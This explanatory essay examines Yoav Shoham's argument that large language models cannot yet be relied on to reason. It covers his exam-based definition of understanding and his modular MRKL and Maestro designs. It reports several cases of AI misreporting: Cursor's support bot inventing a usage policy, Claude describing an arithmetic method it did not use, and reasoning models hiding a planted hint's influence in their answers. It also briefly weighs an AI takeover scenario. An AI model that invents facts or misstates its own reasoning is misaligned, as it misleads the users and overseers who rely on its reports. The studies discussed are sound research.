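# Yoav Shoham on why large language models cannot yet be relied on to reason

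## What Shoham claims, and how his claim changed from 2021 to 2026

Yoav Shoham is an Israeli computer scientist, a professor emeritus at Stanford University and a co-founder of AI21 Labs, a Tel Aviv company that makes large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Since around the end of 2021, Shoham has argued that these models mix brilliant answers with nonsense, and that nobody should rely on them alone where a mistake would have serious consequences. His remedy, which his company also sells, is to build more software around the model.

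Shoham grew up in Haifa and wanted to be an architect, but studied computer science at the Technion, "somewhat reluctantly", as he recalled in spring 2026 in Calcalist's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*. An interest in philosophy led him to artificial intelligence. He went to Yale for a doctorate in 1982 and then taught for about three decades at Stanford, where his colleagues included John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". He founded the AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, sold three start-ups, and since 2023 has chaired the scientific advisory committee of Israel's national AI programme. He started AI21 in 2017 with Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua. The company has since raised $636 million, but it cut its staff from 180 to 70 in May 2026 and Shashua left in July, according to Orbach (2026), in *After Layoffs of More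 Than 60% of the Staff*.

### How a model produces an answer

An LLM writes its answer one small piece at a time. Engineers call the pieces tokens; each is a word or part of a word. At every step the network takes in the question, together with whatever it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random, with those probabilities as the odds, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a question *x* and an answer of *n* tokens, the chance of getting exactly that answer is a product:

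$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In 2021 Shoham used the example of adding 1,123 and 5,813, which makes 6,936. If a model writes the result digit by digit and gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 each time, it gets all four digits right in 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of its attempts. Two people who type the same question at the same moment can therefore get a right answer and a wrong one. An early mistake does more damage in a longer answer, because every later token depends on it. For example, a model that starts describing a court case that never happened will go on to supply a judge and a date.

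Developers can turn off random sampling so that the model always picks the most likely token. The same prompt then gets more or less the same answer every time, though rewording it can still change the answer, and a model whose most likely answer is wrong will be wrong on every run. Random sampling therefore explains why answers to the same prompt vary, but not why a model assigns a high probability to a false answer.

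There are at least two explanations for that. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and chief technology officer of an AI company, blames the training objective in The AI Report's *The Reliability Problem Holding AI Back* (2026). He says that practice at predicting the next token makes a model good at producing what is plausible, which is not always true. Adam Kalai and three co-authors blame the way models are graded, in a paper that OpenAI published in September 2025. According to Iain's summary in *Why AI models hallucinate*, they argue that training and benchmarks reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. A model trained under such a rule will hallucinate, which means presenting invented statements as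 fact.

### From missing reasoning to undependable reasoning

Shoham first made the case in *Language models that reason*, a short forecast for 2022 that he wrote around the end of 2021. He said there that LLMs "don't exhibit true understanding of any kind". His evidence was that OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21's own Jurassic-1 could add one- and two-digit numbers but would "spit out nonsense" when given 1,123 and 5,813. He found this unsurprising, since people don't learn addition from examples alone; someone teaches them the principles. He also wrote that people reason about time, space and causes with symbols that carry meaning, and that such symbols and reasoning "don't emerge from the statistics" in a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He instead wanted neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules and programs.

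Two models' failure at long addition is weak evidence for a claim about all trained networks, and within months Shoham had co-written a paper with a narrower claim. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), dated 3 May 2022 and with Shoham among its seventeen authors, claimed only that "certain reasoning" lies beyond the neural approach. It took no firm position on which tasks belong to the network and which to symbolic methods. It also cited OpenAI's own tests of GPT-3, in which the model added two-digit numbers with 100 per cent accuracy, three-digit numbers with 80.4 per cent, four-digit numbers with 25.5 per cent and five-digit numbers with 9.3 per cent. The decline is more telling than any single figure, because someone who has learned to carry makes a few more mistakes on longer sums but does not go from always right to almost always wrong with three extra digits.

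Shoham still uses a comparison from the same paper. The authors predicted that bigger models and better data would improve the results but would not bring them to "the robustness of an HP calculator from the 1970s". The calculator runs a fixed procedure, so it adds five-digit numbers as dependably as two-digit ones.

On 10 May 2023 Shoham gave an online Stanford seminar on whether machines can really understand. His answers appear in the notice for the seminar, Stanford HAI's *Understanding Understanding* (2023). He is "with Turing", and he thinks LLMs, "as currently built, are necessary but not sufficient". The notice, with an apology for simplifying, presents the British mathematician Alan Turing as a believer in machine understanding and Ada Lovelace and John Searle as doubters. Shoham therefore objects to the present design of LLMs but not, in principle, to the idea of a machine that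 understands.

By 2025 Shoham no longer described reasoning as absent from LLMs. In *AI 'prompt and pray' hasn't cut it in the enterprise*, an opinion piece for Fortune on 10 February 2025, Shoham (2025) called them "knowledge bases and reasoning engines combined" and "truly wondrous". The 2022 paper lists "lack of reasoning" among the limits of language models, while the 2025 article lists "faulty reasoning" instead. He now considered another old complaint, that models lack access to recent or private information, "essentially solved", because software can fetch the documents and feed them to the model.

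In 2025, Shoham argued that LLMs are unreliable and that this is "just their nature". A model defines a probability distribution, so a user gets a probabilistic answer, which is often clever and sometimes "not just wrong but in fact ridiculous". He said the same of reasoning models, which are LLMs trained further to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. He again compared LLMs to a calculator, saying that LLMs do arithmetic poorly and "will never be as reliable".

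"By nature" is too strong as a mathematical claim. A probabilistic model can put 99.9999 per cent of its weight on the right answer, and a user who draws from it will then almost never see a mistake. The error rate depends on how much weight the network leaves on bad answers, and training can change that. The comparison with the calculator still holds in a weaker form, since a network that estimates digits lacks the guarantee that a fixed procedure gives. But it applies only to a model working alone. A product that passes the sum to a calculator is as reliable as the calculator, provided that the model passes the right numbers, and Shoham has recommended this approach since 2022.

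In the Calcalist interview, around Passover 2026, he judged that the field is moving towards systems that people can trust, "but the distance is still significant". An amateur sculptor, he had asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini whether a stone he had was natural. Both gave sensible-sounding arguments from its shape, its hairlines and even its supposed name. His point was that relevant, persuasive arguments can still be wrong, and that nothing in the manner of the answer reveals the error. He also called LLMs "necessary but not sufficient in terms of reliability", repeating a phrase that the 2023 seminar notice had used in answer to a question about understanding.

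His view of understanding has hardly changed. In the 2021 forecast he wrote that models do not understand their guesses and cannot explain them. In 2026 he still held that a model which also produces nonsense "does not truly understand" and usually cannot explain how it reached an answer. He had expected significant advances in combining symbolic and statistical methods during 2022, but in 2026 he expected the two to be combined "eventually".

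The newer claim is easier to defend than the old one. A single clear case of a network reasoning would refute the view that reasoning cannot emerge from training. The claim of unreliability can't be refuted by a single success, because it concerns how consistently a system performs over repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. But unreliability is a matter of degree, so anyone who makes the newer claim has to say what rate of failure is too high, and for what purpose.

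### Too dumb rather than too smart

Shoham's biggest concern about AI follows from these limits. In *AI isn't too smart, it's too dumb*, a Globes interview of 30 March 2025, he said he worries that AI is "too dumb", not that it is "too smart". It does amazing things, he said, but can also be "as dumb as a rock". A year later he told Calcalist that people who promise an end to programming jobs and people who predict the end of the human race make the same mistake. Both "attribute enormous power to artificial intelligence" and overlook what it cannot do.

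Globes had asked Shoham about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI. Shoham replied that he has great respect for Hinton but disagrees with him. He said that whether machines can compete with human intelligence is "a very open question", but that going from there to "death notices for the human race" is a stretch. He guessed that over the next 20 years machines will let people do more and will take over some of their tasks. In about 200 years, he thought, the question will be where the person stops and the machine begins.

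Shoham does worry about AI's ability to imitate people's voices and faces, which means that a familiar face on television no longer proves anything. He told Globes that this "keeps me up at night", and connected it with a wider worry that the shared information liberal democracy rests on is wearing away.

This fear does not fit well with the slogan. A cloned voice is dangerous because it is good, and it doesn't have to be good every time, since a forger can throw away the clumsy attempts and send the one that works. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, a hundred independent attempts have about a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Unreliability protects the victim only if the attacker has a single try or cannot tell a good result from a bad one.

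AI systems can do harm through plain error even when nobody is misusing them, and some of the best examples are Shoham's. In mid-2025, he described one in *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype*. Automated support at Cursor, an AI programming assistant, told customers that they could not use the software on more than one device, a policy the model had made up. He also spoke to Calcalist of a surgeon who decides to operate because of false information. The harm from such an error depends on what the system can do before a person checks its work. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) raises the same concern about a new kind of program that combines and carries out tasks without direct human involvement. "Too dumb" is therefore a reason for alarm about some uses of AI, and Shoham treats it as one when he writes about business.

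His argument is stronger for the more dramatic scenarios. A machine trying to overpower humanity would presumably have to carry out a long plan, and small error rates compound over many steps. If a plan has 200 essential steps and the machine has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, the whole plan succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. But this assumes that nobody repairs a failed step. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again succeeds much more often, and companies are working hard to build such agents.

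The larger gap in the inference is that Hinton's warning was about where AI is heading, which a list of present defects does not answer. GPT-3 got about a quarter of its four-digit sums right. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), though the essay treats the question of whether such models reason as far from settled. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) records that by late November Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. By then Anthropic had also used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Shoham's spring interview predates both results. The second result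 is certain because a checker outside the model verified it, which is the sort of arrangement he recommends, so it does not show that an LLM is reliable on its own. It does show that we cannot infer a limit on later models from an early model's arithmetic.

Others in AI who, like Shoham, have a commercial interest in it have drawn the opposite conclusion. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice and the AI Race* (Shwartz Altshuler, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that systems smarter than people are approaching in important fields, including AI development itself. Shashua, Shoham's former partner, appeared on 2 December under the Globes headline *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026) to talk about his new company.

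Shoham's agnosticism is also a weaker reason for reassurance than he thinks. If nobody knows whether machines can match human intelligence, we cannot rule it out, and even a small probability of human extinction matters. To dismiss the worry, Shoham would have to show that catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and calling it "a stretch" does not show that. Nor does he claim that the limits are permanent. In the Calcalist interview, he expected AI to disappoint its investors in the short term but said that over the next decade the hype "may actually be insufficient".

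## When a machine can be said to understand

Shoham's claim that today's models don't understand large subjects depends on what understanding is. In 2024 he and Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and AI21, proposed a definition based on an exam that a person or a machine could sit, in *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024). Their field was already almost evenly split on whether machines could understand language. Of 480 language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 survey question, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle do so "in some non-trivial sense", according to *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022).

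### The case against and the case for

The best-known argument against machine understanding is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a locked room and answering messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. To people outside, the replies look like those of a Chinese speaker, but the person doesn't understand the messages or the replies. A computer also follows instructions for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the symbols either.

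In a related argument, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller said in 2020 that text teaches a language model the form of language but not its meaning, which links words to something outside the text. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen likewise said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world".

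Experiments have given the sceptics some support. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a language model called BERT that did nearly as well as people on a test of everyday arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the right answers. When they rewrote the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers, agreed in a 2023 conversation that current models have some understanding. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, has written that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave perhaps the best reason to think so, which is retold in *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026). To predict how a detective story ends, a model has to keep track of facts, lies and motives, so training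 it to predict text well forces it to learn about the world the text describes.

There is now direct evidence that models do more than recite. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the network first activates its internal representation of Texas and then uses it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the network, the answer changed to Sacramento (according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025), whereas a memorised answer would have stayed the same.

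This shows that the model combines facts, but not that its words connect to the world. Defenders reply that the words connect to the world through the people who wrote the training text, many of whom had seen Dallas. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both camps are partly right. He argues that neural networks often do understand, but in a "fractured" way, using many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. That would explain why one system can beat experts at a hard task and then fail at an easy one. He leaves language models for separate treatment.

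Leyton-Brown and Shoham agree with some of the sceptics' conclusions but find their arguments weak because key terms are undefined. If one person asserts that a machine needs a model of the world and another denies it, they have no way to settle the dispute. Leyton-Brown and Shoham follow the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is our idea of its practical effects. If a system answers questions as someone who understands would, they think looking inside it would tell us nothing more about whether it understands. This position rules out Searle's argument, but they don't side with Hinton either, because their exam is very hard to pass.

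### Understanding as an exam

Understanding is always of some subject, such as arithmetic, magnetism, or Buddhism. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the subject the scope, and define it as a set of questions *Q* together with a probability distribution Δ for how often each question comes up. Arithmetic for a tenth-grader is therefore a different scope from arithmetic for a Fields Medalist. If a question belongs to the scope, its natural rewordings do too.

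A scoring function *S* then gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means the answer is ridiculous. "I don't know" counts as an answer. It may score 0 as an answer to 1 + 1, but it scored well as an answer to whether P equals NP, a famous computing problem that was unsolved when they wrote.

An agent understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Delta}\,[S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q))]\ \ge\ PG \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{q\sim\Delta}\,[S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q))=0]\ \le\ RID$$

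An agent's average score must reach a passing grade, *PG*, such as 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer must not exceed a very low cap, *RID*. It can therefore pass despite many ordinary mistakes, as long as ridiculous answers are very rare.

To choose the cap, suppose that we want an agent to have a 95 per cent chance of getting through 100 random questions without a single ridiculous answer. Its chance of doing so is (1 − *RID*)¹⁰⁰, and setting this equal to 0.95 gives

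$$RID = 1-0.95^{1/100}\approx 0.000513$$

or one ridiculous answer in about 1,950. (The paper prints 0.00052.) For a test of 1,000 questions, the cap would be about ten times lower.

### How many questions it takes

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so the examiner draws *n* questions at random and records the average score ŝ and the share of ridiculous answers r̂. A lucky or unlucky draw can make both differ from the agent's true values. The procedure allows for this with Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a random sample is likely to stray. They use a measure of the distance between an observed value *x* and a possible true value *y*:

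$$d(x,y)=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

For an accepted risk of error δ, the upper bound *U* and the lower bound *L* are the largest and smallest true values that are still close enough to the observed one:

$$U(x,n,\delta)=\max\{y: d(x,y)\le \tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\},\qquad L(x,n,\delta)=\min\{y: d(x,y)\le \tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\}$$

As *n* grows, the two bounds close in on the observed value. The examiner concludes that the agent understands if

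$$L(\hat s,n,\delta)\ge PG\quad\text{and}\quad U(\hat r,n,\delta)\le RID$$

and that it does not understand if

$$U(\hat s,n,\delta/2)<PG\quad\text{or}\quad L(\hat r,n,\delta/2)>RID$$

In any other case, the examiner reaches no conclusion and needs more questions. The examiner halves the risk in the failing test because either of two errors would be enough to fail an agent wrongly. Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most δ, however large the scope, if the examiner draws the questions independently.

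With δ = 0.05, general competence takes few questions to establish: an agent that averages 0.9 clears a passing grade of 0.7 after only 26. The cap on ridiculous answers makes the exam long. If the agent gives no ridiculous answers, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which falls below the cap only after about 5,800 questions. A single ridiculous answer raises the number to about 11,200.

Failing takes far fewer questions than passing. If an agent gives two ridiculous answers in 40, the lower bound on its rate of ridiculous answers is about 0.0032, six times the cap, so it fails. An agent whose true rate was exactly at the cap would do this badly about once in 5,000 such tests. The examiner must fix the number of questions in advance, because continuing until a second ridiculous answer appears would change these odds.

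The paper estimates that having a person mark one answer costs between 5 and 50 dollars. At 10 dollars each, marking 5,800 answers costs 58,000 dollars, and the developer has to pay again whenever the model is retrained.

### What an explanation is worth

Teachers avoid this problem by asking students to explain their answers, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham do the same. They accept only explanations that amount to an exact procedure, such as a program, an equation or a reference to a particular table. A multiplication procedure covers every multiplication question, so an examiner who trusts the procedure can stop asking such questions.

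In their example, half the scope is multiplication and half is literature. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of the scope that procedure *i* covers, and let *r*ᵢ be 1 if its answers are ridiculous and 0 if they are not. The rest of the scope has share *p̄*, and the examiner draws *n̄* questions from it, of which a share r̂ get ridiculous answers. The condition for passing becomes

$$\sum_i p_i r_i+\bar p\;U(\hat r,\bar n,\delta)\le RID$$

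If the agent uses a correct method of multiplication, the sum on the left is zero and *p̄* is 0.5. The bound on literature can then double to about 0.001, so an agent that gives no ridiculous answers needs about 2,900 literature questions instead of 5,800 mixed ones. If procedures covered 90 per cent of the scope, about 580 questions would be enough.

The matching condition for failing an agent has a misprint, with the procedure's score, *s*, in place of *r*. As printed, the condition would make a perfect method of multiplication add 0.5 to the estimated rate of ridiculous answers, and the agent would fail for using it. The proof calculates the overall rate with *r*, so the theorem still holds after the correction.

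### One conversation with ChatGPT

Leyton-Brown and Shoham conclude that LLMs understand some narrow scopes, such as the capitals of countries, but "invariably fail in larger or more demanding scopes". Their evidence is a single session with ChatGPT on 19 November 2023. They told it that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A started and ended before B ended. They asked whether B or C started first.

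Whether B or C started first cannot be determined. Suppose A lasts from noon until five and B from two until four. If C runs from one until three, C started first; if it runs from half past two until half past three, B did. ChatGPT gave a tidy list of steps and answered that B started first, arguing that C ended before B and so must have started after it. When the user asked whether it was sure and pointed out that events have duration, it apologised and put C before B, with another tidy list of steps.

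This example illustrates fluent nonsense well, but one conversation can't show how often it happens. Shoham and his co-author chose the question themselves, so their theorem doesn't apply to it. They say such cases are not rare but give no count. Although nobody had run the exam, the verdict was probably right for the models of 2023, since a model that gives even one ridiculous answer in 1,000 fails.

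### Who sets the standard

The verdict also depends on choices the mathematics does not settle. The cap of 0.0005 came from picking a test of 100 questions, and a test of ten would have given a cap ten times looser. *RID* is above zero partly because, as the authors note, we say people understand a subject even if they have occasional lapses, but the authors give no figures for how often people lapse. A tired doctor who says something absurd once in 1,000 answers would fail this test, and most of us would still say she understands medicine. It would make more sense to give acknowledged experts the same questions and set the cap by their results.

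Someone then has to decide which answers are ridiculous. In arithmetic, an examiner could reasonably give every wrong sum a zero. The passing grade then becomes irrelevant, and the agent has to be right 99.95 per cent of the time. If near misses get half a mark, the same agent can pass with many more errors. Users can also add to the list of ridiculous answers after seeing them, which stops developers from training for the exam but gives the judge a lot of discretion. The judge also has to be extremely accurate, because one who wrongly gives a zero once in 1,000 answers will do so about six times in 5,800, and even a flawless model will almost never pass.

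Standards of understanding also vary with the setting. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) points out that a physics undergraduate may count as understanding in a seminar but not in front of a panel of astrophysicists. Leyton-Brown and Shoham can handle this by changing the scope. They suggest that where all the questions are open research problems, an agent's best answer might matter more than its average, so solving P versus NP would be enough to show that it understands the theory of computing.

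A count of absurd answers also doesn't show whether they follow a pattern. Queloz and Beckmann argue that someone who understands a subject still makes mistakes, but in a pattern that reflects the limits of their assumptions, while someone who doesn't understand it fails erratically. Two models may give absurd answers equally often, but if one goes wrong only on questions about leap years, its users can learn to check those.

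### Whether models use the methods they describe

Using explanations as a shortcut depends on two explicit assumptions. The agent must really have used the procedure it gives, and it must apply that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers.

Addition is a counterexample to the first. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. But when a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the one. An examiner who believed this would conclude that the model can add numbers of any length, although nobody has shown that its actual method works on long ones.

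Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, but this solves the problem only if the steps are faithful, meaning that the model uses them to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) suggests changing the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes too. If it doesn't, the reasoning may only rationalise an answer that the model reached some other way.

Another method is to slip a hint into the question, such as a remark that the user favours option C, and check whether the model acknowledges the hint when it changes the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models with public weights and 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of those cases. Earlier research had found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend partly on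 how responses are classified, and different methods applied to the same 10,276 responses moved the rate by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would usually not learn of the hint.

A model's written reasoning sometimes reflects how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and other research that found models still writing long after they had settled on an answer. Anthropic saw both kinds of behaviour in Claude. Claude's steps for the square root of 0.64 matched what happened inside the network, but for the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no trace of the calculation Claude claimed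 to have done. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, so it could have missed the calculation.

In his 2026 interview with Calcalist, Shoham added that models sometimes make up explanations afterwards. His view that they usually can't explain their answers is hard to support when results vary this much between models and tasks. But passing his exam requires far more than explanations that are usually faithful. If a procedure covers half the scope and the model departs from it once in 1,000 questions, with ridiculous results, those errors alone nearly reach the cap.

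The paper mentions that the model can be asked to write a program that produces the answer, which avoids relying on the model's description of its own method. If a computer then runs the program, the stated method is certainly the one used. In that case, the model and the computer together pass the exam.

### Compact methods

Shoham's complaint about made-up explanations is hard to reconcile with his own definition. In 2024 he and Leyton-Brown wrote that looking at an agent's internal state adds nothing useful to its observed competence, but how a model reached its answer is a fact about its internal state. In the same interview, Shoham named compactness as another element of understanding. He said that understanding multiplication takes a short procedure that works for all products, rather than memorising them.

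*Machine understanding* (Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conflict with two imaginary programs. The first uses a table of measurements to look up how far an object falls, and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The second computes the distance from Newton's laws but ignores air resistance, and gets 76 per cent. If the scope contains only the times in the table, the first program does better by the 2024 definition, though Shoham in 2026 would presumably prefer the second.

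A large enough scope removes much of the conflict. A table of products for all pairs of numbers below 10,000 has 100 million entries, which a computer can store, but a table for 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰. Anything that passes an exam on 20-digit multiplication must therefore use a shorter method, so compactness doesn't have to be a separate requirement.

That works for multiplication, but medicine and literature have no known short procedure. Queloz and Beckmann describe the trade-off with a formula from information theory. A learner looks for a model *M* of the data *D* that minimises

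$$L(D\mid M)+\lambda L(M)$$

where *L*(*M*) is the length of the model's description, *L*(*D* | *M*) is the length of what the model fails to predict, and λ is the weight given to simplicity. They expect systems trained only for accurate prediction to end up with what they call opaque understanding, in which the predictions are good but the model is enormous and nobody can read it. People prefer short principles partly because they have to teach them and to convince others that they know what they are doing. On this account, a network without a compact method may still understand its subject, though less deeply. But an examiner can check a short method by reading it, and with an opaque network has to go back to asking thousands of random questions.

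## Whether reliability has to come from software around the model

Shoham told Globes in March 2025 that a business whose AI is brilliant 95 per cent of the time and talks nonsense the other 5 per cent is "dead". He said the errors are hidden in long, fluent text. If the bad answers were labelled, a company could throw them away and still have a very useful product. Because they aren't, somebody has to check every answer, and checking a financial summary properly can take as long as writing it.

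The 95 per cent figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but a 5 per cent rate of nonsense is about a hundred times the cap in the exam that Shoham and Leyton-Brown proposed. Shoham does not apply the rule everywhere. He told Calcalist in 2026 that AI is reasonable for weather forecasting, where nobody can do better than a statistical prediction, and that inaccuracies in artists' images and videos do little harm.

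### What a check is worth

A model that gets each step of a task right 95 per cent of the time will complete ten independent steps correctly in about 60 per cent of attempts (0.95¹⁰). If a checker catches 90 per cent of the errors and a person redoes whatever it rejects, only 0.5 per cent of steps still contain an error. The ten-step task then succeeds about 95 per cent of the time, the same rate as with an unchecked model that makes a tenth as many errors.

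Both sums assume independent errors, which are rare in practice. Correlation between errors within a task can help. If all the errors fall in the same 5 per cent of tasks, the other 95 per cent are error-free, however many steps they involve. But a checker is less useful when its errors are correlated with the model's. Suppose the model gets 5 per cent of steps wrong, and the checker shares its false belief in 40 per cent of those cases and catches 90 per cent of the other errors. Then 2.3 per cent of steps are still wrong after the check, and adding more checkers with the same false beliefs cannot bring the figure below 2 per cent.

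*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) recounts an experiment in which GPT-4 had to plan how to rearrange a set of blocks. Its first plan was valid for 40 of 100 problems. When a conventional program checked each plan against the rules and reported any errors back to GPT-4, the number of valid plans rose to 88. When GPT-4 judged its own plans instead, it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. A newer model would probably judge plans better, but a conventional program doesn't share a language model's errors.

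People make mistakes too, as Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired Israeli general and security scholar, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence* in November 2026. The alternative to AI is usually to give the work to people, he wrote, and they get tired, conceal mistakes and sometimes act dishonestly. He was writing about AI safety in general, but his point also applies to Shoham's argument, because a 5 per cent error rate is disqualifying only if the alternative does better.

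Shoham's best answer is that AI makes a different kind of error. He compares it to a brilliant employee who can destroy the company with a wave of the hand, whereas a company knows roughly what mistakes its clerks make and can supervise them accordingly. Ben-Israel's recommendations are still close to Shoham's. He wants companies to limit what AI agents can access, monitor the agents and intervene when necessary, and all of these controls lie outside the model.

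Whether a check is worth having depends on what it costs. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *q* the share of errors the check catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, *c* the cost of one check, *f* the share of good answers it wrongly rejects, and *r* the cost of each wrong rejection. Checking pays if

$$e\,q\,L > c+(1-e)\,f\,r$$

If a model gets 5 per cent of its answers wrong, and a check catches 90 per cent of those errors and rejects no good answers, each check is worth up to 4.5 per cent of the loss from a wrong answer. For a bank that loses 1,000 dollars on a wrong answer, that is 45 dollars, which buys some of an expert's time. For a shop that loses two dollars on a bad product description, it is nine cents. The French retailer Fnac, an AI21 customer, sensibly started with product descriptions and moved on to customer service replies once it trusted the technology.

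### A calculator for the language model

Shoham and his colleagues set out a detailed version of the remedy in 2022 (Karpas et al.) and called it MRKL, for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language (pronounced "miracle"). A MRKL system has a set of modules and a router, a neural network that sends each request to the module best able to answer it. Some modules are neural, such as a general LLM or a smaller specialised one. Others are symbolic, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a company database. One module can pass its output to another. If no module fits, the router sends the request to the general LLM.

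The paper calls this last arrangement a "safe fallback". It guarantees an answer but not a correct one, because the request goes to the language model, whose nonsense was the reason for building the system. The other advantages are more convincing. Engineers can add a module by retraining only the router, and the system can give the real reason for some answers, which is that a calculator produced the number.

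A calculator needs exact inputs, so something has to turn a sentence about twelve balls, one of them lost, into 12 − 1. Karpas and colleagues tested this step on a version of Jurassic-1 with 7 billion weights. They trained it only on one-digit problems to pass the right numbers and operation to a calculator. It handled additions of up to nine digits without a mistake. For multiplication, it scored 98 per cent at six digits and 100 per cent at all other lengths. GPT-3, adding without a calculator, got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right.

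The two models had different jobs, so the comparison says little about which was the better model. GPT-3 had to add, while Jurassic-1 had to copy two numbers into the right places, which gets hardly any harder as the numbers get longer. The design works by giving the network an easier task. But the easier task goes wrong in its own ways, as other results from the same paper show:

| Training problems | Test problems | Correct answers |
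|---|---|---|
| Numbers as digits | Numbers as words | 15.6% |
| Numbers as words | Numbers as digits | 98.7% |
| Numbers as words | Numbers as words | 98.8% |
| Addition | Division | 47.7% |
| Subtraction | Division | 18.3% |

A model trained on sums written in digits, such as "58 plus 12", usually failed on sums written in words, such as "twenty seven plus thirteen". The calculator does every sum correctly, so all these errors arose when the model passed the sum to it. They are hard to notice because the calculator returns an exact answer even when it is given the wrong sum.

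Training on number words removed most of the problem, but only for a variation that the engineers had thought of. Even then the model got 12 problems in 1,000 wrong. If every wrong sum counts as ridiculous, that error rate is more than twenty times the cap in Shoham's exam.

### From MRKL to Maestro

In Fortune in 2025, Shoham called such arrangements "AI systems" and presented them as a response to four shortcomings of LLMs: the models lack recent and private data, make reasoning errors, cost a lot to use, and give users little control over the other three. A system can fetch documents, pass arithmetic to a calculator and limit how much computing each question gets. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, could take half an hour and cost several dollars to answer one question, whether or not the question required it.

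Faulty reasoning is the hardest of the four. Shoham's example is a financial analyst who uses AI to project a company's future. The system can send the arithmetic to a calculator, but he concedes that mapping out scenarios and judging how likely they are does not suit "highly specific algorithms". He says that AI systems will impose "checks and balances", but he does not explain what could check such judgements about next year's revenue, which does not follow exact rules as the blocks in the GPT-4 experiment do.

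AI21 launched a product called Maestro to do this work in March 2025. A customer writes a prompt, lists requirements and sets a budget. Maestro breaks the task into smaller steps, simulates several ways of carrying them out and picks the one most likely to give a correct answer, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). AI21 explains in its documentation that Maestro then checks the output against each requirement, repairs whatever falls short and returns a report with scores. Maestro works with other companies' models as well as AI21's own.

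The requirements in the documentation cover things like format, tone and content rules. An answer can meet all of them and still be false. The made-up policy that Cursor's automated support gave users could have been polite, short and correctly formatted. A customer can add other requirements, such as that every figure in a summary must appear in the source document, but someone has to think of each rule, and software has to be able to test it.

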